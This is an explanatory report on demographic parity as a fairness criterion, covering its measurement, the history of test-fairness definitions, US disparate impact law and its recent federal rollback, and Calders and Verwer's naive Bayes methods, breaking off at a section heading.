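# Demographic parity: its origin and its cost to qualified members of disadvantaged groups

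## What demographic parity requires and how it is measured

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for rules that decide who receives something desirable, such as a loan, a job interview or a university place. It requires the rule to select the same share of every demographic group. If a bank approves 40% of the men who apply, it must also approve 40% of the women. Toon Calders, Sicco Verwer and colleagues at Eindhoven took up the criterion in machine learning in 2009 and 2010, and critics have since objected that equal selection rates don't reflect who is qualified. People tend to mix up two questions in this dispute: how much accuracy a decision-maker gives up to reach equal rates, and whether the people made worse off include qualified members of the disadvantaged group, whom the criterion is meant to protect.

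### Classifiers, labels and groups

A classifier is a rule that takes in facts about a person and returns a yes or a no. A bank's classifier might take in income and payment history and return "approve" or "refuse". Engineers usually build one by training a computer program on many past cases, each with a recorded outcome called the label. The program looks for patterns that connect the facts to the label.

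A label can differ from the outcome the decision-maker cares about. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, analyses US credit data in which the label marks people who fell at least 90 days behind on any account, or who acquired a new debt-collection or public-record entry. That is close to, but not the same as, failing to repay a particular loan. In this report, a person is qualified if their true outcome, whatever their label, justifies a favourable decision. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified.

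The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race. A classifier is group-blind if this attribute is not one of its inputs at decision time.

### Equal selection rates

Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and A for the sensitive attribute. Demographic parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

for every pair of groups a and b. Each side is a selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. With more than two groups it comes to the same thing to require that each group's rate equal the overall rate. Statisticians would say that the decision is independent of the attribute: learning that someone got the loan tells you nothing about their group.

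The criterion has many names. The most common are statistical parity and independence, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) adds equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking.

The formula for demographic parity does not include the label, so an auditor can check a bank's decisions on the day it makes them, years before anyone knows which borrowers repaid. The main objection to the criterion also stems from this omission. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from Fairlearn, an open-source software library for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, says the criterion's usefulness depends on assuming either that the data misrepresent the world or that the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust. The first assumption would hold for a résumé filter trained on the decisions of managers who passed over good female applicants.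 Where neither assumption holds, according to the guide, the measure may not be meaningful.

The formula also does not determine which individuals are selected. Two banks can both approve 40% of each group but approve almost entirely different people. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that every model that perfectly satisfies parity corresponds to some matching of people in one group with people in the other, where matched people receive the same prediction. Many matchings are possible, and some are bad.

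### The gap and the ratio

Real classifiers seldom satisfy parity exactly, so researchers measure how far they deviate from it. The parity gap, which Calders and Verwer call the discrimination score, is the advantaged group's selection rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The impact ratio is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's. Perfect parity means a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. With several groups, Fairlearn compares the highest rate with the lowest. In its sample data, three groups have selection rates of 75%, 50% and 50%, which gives a gap of 25 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67.

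The gap and the ratio can differ sharply in how much disparity they show. Suppose one employer interviews 50% of men and 45% of women, while a second interviews 6% of men and 1% of women. Both have a gap of 5 points, but the first has an impact ratio of 0.9 and the second a ratio of 0.17, because men who apply there are six times as likely as women to get an interview. The second employer would still pass a common test that requires a gap below 10 points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a gap of that size as broadly acceptable, and describes the threshold as a research convention with no binding legal force. The best-known threshold for the ratio is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation.

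Measurements in *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) show that a disparity can be small as a difference in rates but large as a ratio, or the reverse. The study showed photographs of faces to eight AI models that read both images and text, and counted how often each model gave an adverse answer, such as that the person looked sick. InternVL3 gave adverse answers in the healthcare questions for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces, a gap of only 0.8 points but a ratio of 9. Llama 3.2 gave them for 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3.

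Those ratios count bad outcomes. When good outcomes are counted instead, InternVL3, which looked far worse than Llama, looks far better. InternVL3 gave no adverse answer for 99.1% of Black faces and 99.9% of Asian faces, an impact ratio of 0.99. Llama's figures are 42.0% and 53.8%, a ratio of 0.78. For each model, the percentage-point gap between the groups is the same for both outcomes. Readers of a published ratio need to know which outcome it counts, especially in lending, where many models predict default and a "positive" prediction is bad news for the applicant.

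Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, prefers differences because ratios grow fast when few people are selected. This is a good reason when samples are small. If the second employer above had 100 applicants of each sex, interviewing one more woman would double the ratio from 0.17 to 0.33 but narrow the gap by only one percentage point. Still, for a woman applying there, the sixfold difference is arguably what matters, and both numbers are easy to report.

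### Scores and cut-offs

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no. The score is often an estimated probability that the person is qualified, and the decision-maker selects everyone above a cut-off. Demographic parity, as defined so far, depends on both the score and the cut-off.

The same model can satisfy demographic parity at one cut-off and violate it at another. Suppose that 40% of each of two groups score above 0.5, but 30% of the first group and only 10% of the second score above 0.7. A cut-off of 0.5 gives perfect parity. If the bank becomes more cautious and raises the cut-off to 0.7, the gap rises from 0 to 20 points and the ratio falls to one third, although the model hasn't changed. Equalising the average score doesn't solve this. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, the averages match, but a cut-off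 of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) defines a stricter criterion, strong demographic parity, which requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group. Selection rates then match at every cut-off, provided that the decision-maker uses the same cut-off for everybody. The criterion also applies to predictions that aren't converted into a yes or no, such as an interest rate or a salary. For these, *OT-FairBoost* (2026) requires the share of people with a prediction below any given value to be equal across groups.

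A natural way to measure departures from strong parity is to compute the gap at every possible cut-off between 0 and 1 and take the average. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) does this with the absolute value of Calders and Verwer's score. Jiang and colleagues prove that for two groups the average equals two other quantities:

- the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions, meaning the smallest average amount by which one group's scores have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution;
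- the share of decisions in that group that such a move would change, on average, if the cut-off were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The measure therefore has a practical interpretation as well as a geometric one. But because it is an average, it can hide a large gap at a particular cut-off. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Kim and colleagues list among the alternatives, is the largest gap at any single cut-off. A bank that does not yet know where it will set its cut-off might reasonably prefer it.

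Training for strong parity seems to make ordinary parity more consistent across cut-offs. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) trains decision trees with an adjustable weight on strong parity. As the weight rises, the parity gap shrinks and varies less from one cut-off to another.

### Neighbouring criteria

Four other criteria come up constantly in arguments about demographic parity.

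Conditional parity requires groups to have equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some respect the decision-maker may legitimately consider, such as education. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men had the higher admission rate overall, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and a department-by-department analysis found bias against women in four of 85 departments and bias against men in six. Choosing the condition is hard because, as *Classification* points out, an employer can discriminate by demanding more education than the job needs, and conditioning on education would then hide the discrimination.

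Equal opportunity requires that the true positive rate, the share of qualified people who are selected, be equal across groups. Equalized odds adds the requirement that the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who are selected, also be equal.

A score is calibrated within each group if, in every group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified, and likewise for every other score.

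A short identity connects these criteria to demographic parity. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) writes the selection rate of a group as

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are qualified and selected plus the share who are unqualified and selected. A parity gap can therefore come from differences between groups in true positive rates, false positive rates or base rates. These differences can cancel out, so the gap can be zero even when the rates differ.

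Google's *Fairness*, a set of teaching materials on machine learning, gives the example of a university with 80 applicants from a majority group, 35 of them qualified, and 20 from a minority group, 15 of them qualified. The university admits 16 majority applicants and 4 minority applicants, all of them qualified. Both groups have a selection rate of 20%, so parity holds, but the university has admitted 46% of the qualified majority applicants and only 27% of the qualified minority applicants. This happens because the minority has the higher base rate, with 75% of its applicants qualified against 44% of the majority's. If the disadvantaged group had the lower base rate, admitting only qualified applicants at equal selection rates would accept a larger share of its qualified members than of the other group's.

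The identity also explains why a classifier generally cannot satisfy all the criteria at once. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, both groups have the same true and false positive rates, so the parity gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. Similarly, if a score is calibrated within each group, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores.

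### How engineers enforce parity

Engineers can adjust the training data, the training process, or the resulting scores. The early Eindhoven methods mostly changed the data (massaging and reweighing) or the model (a pair of naive Bayes classifiers, one for each group). Current practice relies heavily on the three techniques below, which differ in whether they require knowing an applicant's group when the decision is made.

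The simplest way to achieve demographic parity is to keep the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. To keep its total number of loans fixed, a bank would lower the cut-off for the group with the lower selection rate and raise it for the other until the rates are equal. Fairlearn includes a tool that does this, with demographic parity as its default constraint. The tool tries the possible cut-offs for each group and, among the combinations that satisfy the constraint, keeps the one that scores best on accuracy or another chosen objective.

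Exact equality between groups usually requires some randomness. Several people may share a score, so one cut-off may select slightly too few people and the next slightly too many. In a worked example on hospital readmissions that required equal true positive rates for men and women, Fairlearn's tool gave a positive prediction to every woman with a score above 0.110 and to a random 37% of women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110.

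This method needs the sensitive attribute for every new applicant. It also treats two people with identical scores differently because of their group, which, according to Fairlearn, may count as disparate treatment under US law or direct discrimination under EU law.

**A constraint or penalty during training.** Here the engineer changes what the training program tries to achieve. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, ask for the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose selection rate in each group lies within a small tolerance of the overall rate. Their algorithm works in rounds:

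1. It trains an ordinary classifier on the data, with weights that set the cost of each possible mistake.
2. It measures each group's selection rate and raises the price of whichever violations it finds.
3. It converts the new prices into new weights and trains again.

After enough rounds, the average of all these classifiers comes close to the best available compromise. The final rule picks one of the classifiers at random for each applicant and applies it.

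A looser version adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the distance between the groups' score distributions. The weight on the penalty controls the tradeoff between accuracy and parity. Jiang and colleagues use such a penalty for logistic regression, and *OT-FairBoost* uses one for boosted decision trees, which build up a prediction from many small trees.

Training methods need the sensitive attribute in the historical data to measure each group's rate. They don't need it at decision time unless the engineer makes it one of the model's inputs. Žliobaitė holds that a learning algorithm may use the attribute but the finished model should not.

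The division is not strict. *Classification* notes that many features, each only weakly related to sex or race, can together predict it accurately, so a classifier can act on group membership without having it as an input. Training that rewards equal selection rates encourages the classifier to use those features.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. To enforce demographic parity, the method finds a compromise distribution, called the barycenter, that lies between the groups' score distributions, and moves every group's scores onto it. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes optimal transport as particularly prominent in work on enforcing demographic parity, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists it among the main ways to correct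 a finished model.

A single score can be adjusted to satisfy strong parity fairly simply. The adjustment that minimises squared changes keeps each person's rank within their own group and gives them the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. If the groups are of equal size and the person at the 80th percentile scores 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, both receive 0.7. Doing this at every percentile makes the two distributions identical, so strong parity holds.

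The basic method looks up a person's rank within their group, so it needs the sensitive attribute at decision time. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, call this the "aware" setting and also study the "unaware" one, where the attribute is missing when the prediction is made. They report that guessing each person's group from their other features, then correcting the score as if the guess were true, generally fails to achieve parity. A method designed for the unaware setting can achieve it, but even the best such predictor still uses how likely a person is, given their other features, to belong to each group.

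Exact parity can make predictions much less accurate, so much recent work looks for partial versions. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) enforces parity on only part of the distribution of predictions. Generali Lince and colleagues instead penalize the remaining disparity, and they find that the form of the penalty determines who is affected. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the groups' predictions, everyone's prediction moves part of the way towards what it would be under exact parity. If it depends only on how many people get predictions that the other group does not match, the method gives identical predictions to pairs from the two groups that are easy to align and leaves the other predictions unchanged.

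### A running example

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups. In Group A, the advantaged group, 600 applicants are qualified, meaning they would repay. In Group B, the disadvantaged group, 300 are qualified.

| | Applicants | Qualified | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

With a perfect predictor, the lender approves all 900 people who would repay and nobody else. In both groups the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0%, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. Its selection rates are 60% and 30%, which gives a parity gap of 30 points and an impact ratio of 0.5. The whole gap comes from the difference in base rates.

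## Equal selection rates in testing and employment law

A rule can pick exactly the right people and still select two groups at different rates. Psychologists who studied school and job tests were arguing about this four decades before Calders and Verwer published their 2010 classifiers. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had outlawed discrimination by most employers and by universities that take federal money, and researchers wanted to know when a test was unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) matches the definitions from that period to the ones machine learning researchers use now. Most of the earlier definitions took account of how well people later did in college or at work. Only one came close to demographic parity, and its inventor gave it little attention.

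### The test-fairness debate

In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed a definition of test bias. Suppose a college uses one formula to predict every student's grades from their test score. The test is biased if the predictions for one group are consistently too high or too low. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, though Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades may also be biased. Cleary's definition does not depend on selection rates, so a college using an unbiased test can admit a much larger share of one group than of another.

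Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how people use a test. He wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. Suppose the lender in the running example can afford only 450 loans and still predicts perfectly. Thorndike's rule gives 300 loans to Group A and 150 to Group B, which is half the qualified people in each group. Demographic parity gives 225 to each group, which is 38% of the qualified people in Group A and 75% of those in Group B. The two rules give the same result only when the base rates are equal.

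Thorndike's rule shares a weakness with demographic parity: a lender could meet it by approving the right number of people from each group, even if they were the wrong people. Nancy Cole's 1973 definition addresses this by requiring that the same share of people who would succeed be selected from every group, a condition now called equal opportunity. That same year, Robert Linn described the reverse condition, that the same share of selected people succeed in every group, but did not advocate it.

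In 1971, Richard Darlington gave the definition closest to demographic parity. He restated the debate as a question about correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If groups differ in later success (Y), how strongly may the test score (R) correlate with group membership (A) before the test is unfair? He listed four answers, which the table shows for a correlation of 0.2 between group and success, the value in his graph.

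| Definition | Permitted correlation between group and score | If score and success correlate at 0.5 | If the test is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cleary's | ρ(A,Y) ÷ ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2. Thorndike's | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3. No link between group and score among equally successful people | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4. No correlation at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three definitions conflict when a test is mediocre but converge as it improves. The fourth, which requires zero correlation between test scores and group membership, doesn't converge with them, because even a perfect test violates it when groups differ in success, just as the perfect lender violates demographic parity. With two groups, zero correlation requires only equal average scores, which is a weaker condition than demographic parity.

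The debate faded soon after 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to it. In the lead article, Petersen and Novick argued that criteria based on group parity could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted decision-makers to state how much they valued reducing disadvantage and then maximise the expected benefit. Darlington had similarly proposed in 1971 that institutions decide openly how to balance accuracy against cultural factors. In 2001, Cole wrote that the research had produced no generally agreed way to determine whether a test is fair.

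### The four-fifths rule

Regulators needed a rule they could apply without settling that argument, so they compared selection rates. A panel of 32 professionals advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission drew up the 80% test in 1971. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

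Suppose 200 men and 100 women take an employer's test, and 100 men and 35 women pass. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, below the threshold of 0.80. If 40 women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the employer would have met the rule, despite a parity gap of 10 percentage points. Demographic parity would require 50 women to pass.

The 80% threshold is only a rule of thumb. Agencies can treat a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and courts have questioned the choice of that figure since the 1980s.

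### Why disparate impact is not demographic parity

A ratio below four fifths is evidence for a disparate impact claim, but it does not by itself prove that the employer broke the law. A disparate impact claim is a claim that a practice which looks neutral puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

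Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers set out the three steps of a claim:

1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
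3. If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

Demographic parity has no equivalent of the second and third steps. Suppose an employer's applicants have the same base rates as the lender's, and its test identifies the qualified ones perfectly. The employer's impact ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the test is as job-related as a test can be, and no equally accurate test could produce a smaller disparity, since it would have to select the same people. The employer should win the case despite violating demographic parity.

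An employer who forces selection rates to match can also break the law. New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam in which white firefighters had outscored the others, because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a suit. Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct a statistical imbalance, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned race-norming, which ranks test-takers only against others of their own race.

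Critics accept that employers have a defence but argue that it is too burdensome to use. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the Uniform Guidelines for a study showing that a test predicts job performance. An employer can avoid that work by selecting people from each group at equal rates. For this reason the office describes the EEOC's traditional approach as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The Supreme Court had already warned in 1989 that liability based on raw workforce statistics would leave many employers with quotas as their only practical option.

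In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes the same law as a protection for qualified workers. Burrows says any screening device, including one that uses AI, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Both descriptions can be true. A poor screen rejects people who could do the job, and a disparate impact claim gives them a way to challenge it. But if proving that a good screen works is expensive enough, some employers will probably drop it or adjust its results. The law's pressure on employers to equalise selection rates therefore depends heavily on how hard the second step is.

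### The federal retreat since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. The order could not change Title VII or the court decisions interpreting it.

Agencies have since acted one by one. According to the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, reports emerged in September 2025 that the EEOC would end investigations of charges alleging only disparate impact. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact discrimination cases in August. According to Law360's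 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, it argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

The most detailed criticism of the old approach is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

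This would make the second step very easy for employers. The practices that the office presumes to be job-related include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The office distinguishes *Griggs* on the ground that it involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Even so, a qualified applicant rejected because of a weak but plausible test would have little chance of winning unless they could prove that a better option existed.

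The opinion is not a court ruling, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that it binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and some states have recently strengthened their own disparate impact laws, according to the National Law Review.

The EEOC may soon drop the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency later sent the rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. Employers would still be liable under the statute, but they would lose the official method for proving that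 a test is job-related.

The EEOC also plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This may matter more than the loss of the 80% threshold, because even with a different threshold, nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who applied and who was selected.

### Audits and the dispute over state AI laws

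New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the number might help someone who wants to sue under another law.

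For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may be a poor guide to the employer's actual decisions, since equal rates at one cut-off don't guarantee equal rates at another. A tool with a published ratio of 1 could still produce very unequal interview rates if the employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates. The audit also doesn't measure whether high scorers do the job well.

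State laws that restrict algorithmic discrimination go further. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that Colorado's 2024 law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

The objection is correct about a bare requirement to equalise selection rates, or even to reach a ratio of four fifths, when the model is accurate and base rates differ. To raise its impact ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, the perfect lender can keep approving all 600 qualified people in Group A and approve 480 people in Group B, including 180 who won't repay. Or it can approve only the 300 qualified people in Group B and cut Group A's approvals to 375, refusing 225 people who would repay. Either way the lender makes new mistakes,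 but it still approves every qualified member of Group B.

Colorado's 2024 law had no such requirement. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact and asked companies to use reasonable care to prevent it. If "unlawful" carries over the defences in existing discrimination law, a lender with an accurate and relevant model would have a defence against a complaint about unequal rates. The objection also assumes that the original outputs are true. If a model has learned from biased decisions, correcting its scores could make them more accurate.

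## Calders and Verwer's 2010 classifiers

In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) suppose that past decision-makers favoured one group. They look for a classifier whose decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute, which is demographic parity under another name. As a practical motive, they say that a company that naively trained a model on data from such decisions could face huge fines. All three of their solutions modify naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies probabilities. The paper received a Test of Time Award, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

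### When labels are biased and when they aren't

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the kind of data the Eindhoven group had in mind. An employment bureau wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs. It wants to know who suits each job, but it trains its model on old records that count a match as successful if the company hired the person. Companies systematically favoured white men for board positions, so the model learns to favour them too.

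This can happen without prejudice. In another of their scenarios, researchers ask hospital patients vague questions such as whether they are anxious, and the interviewer who covers Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. A model trained on the answers would predict unusually high rates of anxiety in Eindhoven. If the interviewers are the only reason for the difference, forcing the predicted rates to be equal makes the model more accurate about the patients, even though its predictions match fewer of the labels.

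In the group's third scenario, a bank can't observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage if the borrower lost their job. If such help is more common in one ethnic group, ethnicity predicts repayment, and a bank that uses it will make better forecasts. Kamiran and Calders call using ethnicity this way ethically and legally unacceptable. They also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers have more accidents.

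In the mortgage and insurance cases, the labels are correct. Equal rates are then a restriction that society places on the decision-maker, and they reduce accuracy. The effect on qualified people in the disadvantaged group may also depend on whether the labels are correct. Equal rates can get some of them hired if employers had overlooked good candidates. But when the labels were right, the data already showed who was qualified, and at least some of the people who gain from equal rates are unqualified.

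In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) state explicitly that requiring independence implies that the training labels may be unfair or unreliable. They contrast independence with later criteria that take the labels as fair.

The 2010 paper measures bias with the discrimination score, which is the parity gap. Kamiran and Calders defend this choice by noting that the standard statistical test for whether two proportions differ has the same difference in its numerator. They concede that similar arguments would support using a ratio instead.

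### The red-lining effect

Deleting the sensitive attribute before training often fails to prevent discrimination, because other attributes carry the same information. A bank that never recorded race, for example, could still discriminate by address. Researchers call this the red-lining effect, after the practice of drawing red lines on a map around minority neighbourhoods where banks would not lend.

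The 2010 paper's example, retold in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012), uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men in the data do, compared with 11% of the women, a gap of 0.19. When a naive Bayes classifier is trained with sex as an input, the gap in its predictions is 0.34. Removing sex from the inputs reduces this to 0.28, which is still wider than the gap in the actual incomes.

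Kamiran and Calders ran the same comparison with decision trees, which classify people by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Gap with the sensitive attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| US census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| US communities and crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

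Deleting the attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data but barely changed it in the other three datasets. The difference presumably depends on how well the remaining attributes predict the deleted one. The US census data include family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) reports that home ownership is a good predictor of age in the German credit data.

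The red-lining effect shows that a group-blind classifier can have a large parity gap, but not that the gap is unjustified. If home ownership predicts repayment equally well at every age, a model that uses it will select older people more often because more of them own homes, not because of their age as such. The Eindhoven group revised its criterion in 2011 to allow for such explanations.

### How naive Bayes works

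Naive Bayes compares two explanations for what it knows about a person: that they belong with the positive cases, or with the negative ones. Suppose half of a bank's past applicants got a loan. Of those who did, 80% had a steady job and 60% owned a home. Of those who didn't, 40% had a steady job and 30% owned a home. For a new applicant with both, the classifier multiplies:

- approve: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24
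- refuse: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

The first product is larger, so the bank approves the loan. The score is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.06), or 0.8.

The method is "naive" because it assumes that the features are unrelated among people with the same label. But people with steady jobs are more likely to own homes, so the classifier counts some of the same evidence twice and produces probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. The method is still popular because training requires little more than counting.

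The 0.5 at the start of each product is the prior, the probability of each label before the classifier looks at any features.

### Changing the probability of a positive decision

The simplest of the three methods changes only the prior. An ordinary naive Bayes model treats sex as one more feature and estimates how common women are among the positive cases. Allgood, Ehrlich and colleagues reimplemented this method and the next one in *That's Not Fair*. They explain that Calders and Verwer instead store the probability of a positive label for each sex. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but the second gives each group its own prior, which the program can adjust without changing anything else.

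The adjustment is a loop, which Kamishima and colleagues print in full in their 2017 paper:

1. Classify everyone in the training data and compute the parity gap. If the gap has gone, stop.
2. If the model makes fewer positive decisions than there are positive labels in the data, raise the disadvantaged group's prior slightly.
3. Otherwise, lower the advantaged group's prior slightly.
4. Return to step 1 with the new priors.

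To change a prior, the program edits its tally of labels without changing any individual's label. In the running example, Group A has 600 positive and 400 negative labels, and Group B has 300 and 700, for a total of 900 positives. Suppose a naive Bayes model trained on these data approves fewer than 900 people. The program then moves 4 labels, equal to 1% of Group A's 400 negatives, from Group B's negative tally to its positive tally. Group B now has 304 positives and 696 negatives, so its prior rises from 30% to 30.4%. If the model approves 900 people or more, the program instead moves 3 labels, equal to 1% of Group B's 300 positives, from Group A's positive tally to its negative tally. Group A's prior falls from 60% to 59.7%.

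Raising a group's prior has the same effect as lowering its cut-off. If the loop raises Group B's prior from 30% to 50%, the classifier approves the members who originally scored at least 0.3, instead of at least 0.5. Verwer and Calders (2013), in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models*, describe the method as setting different thresholds for different communities.

The loop can raise the disadvantaged group's prior but never lower it, so anyone in that group whom the original naive Bayes model would have approved, qualified or not, still gets approved. The loop harms advantaged applicants who lose their approval, and the lender if it approves more people who won't repay. The guarantee is only relative to the original model, so qualified women whom that model underrated may still be rejected.

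The original algorithm may never stop, so Kamishima and colleagues added a check that halts it if a tally would fall below zero. The final number of approvals can also differ from the number of positive labels, because the loop ends as soon as the gap closes.

### One model for each group

The adjusted-prior method still assumes that each feature means the same thing for everybody. That might be wrong. A career break could be a strong sign of low earnings for men and a weak one for women, for example. Calders and Verwer's second method therefore splits the training data by sex and trains a separate naive Bayes model on each half. Kamishima and colleagues write the result as

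P(Y, X, S) = P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(X₁ | Y, S) × P(X₂ | Y, S) × …

where Y is the label, S the sensitive attribute and X₁, X₂ and so on the other features. In ordinary naive Bayes, each feature depends on the label alone.

Everyone in each model's training data has the same sex, so the model can't use sex to distinguish between applicants. But the two models can still select at very different rates, because one was trained on a group with many positive labels and the other on a group with few. The program balances them with the same loop as before, then scores each new applicant with the model for their group.

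According to Kamishima and colleagues' 2012 paper, Calders and Verwer found this the best of their three methods. It is also the easiest to object to, since the bank must know each applicant's sex and apply a different model to men and women. Calders later argued, with Kamiran, that a classifier should ideally not use the sensitive attribute when it makes predictions. They warned of "reverse discrimination" and thought it contradictory to use sex in order to make decisions independent of sex. Verwer and Calders acknowledged in their 2013 chapter that all three methods can be seen as ways to introduce positive discrimination.

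Even so, the method remains influential. In *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026) propose a classifier between the two designs. It estimates how features relate to labels within each group and across everybody, and combines the two estimates using an adjustable weight. It then tunes a separate decision boundary for each group.

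### A hidden label for the unbiased decision

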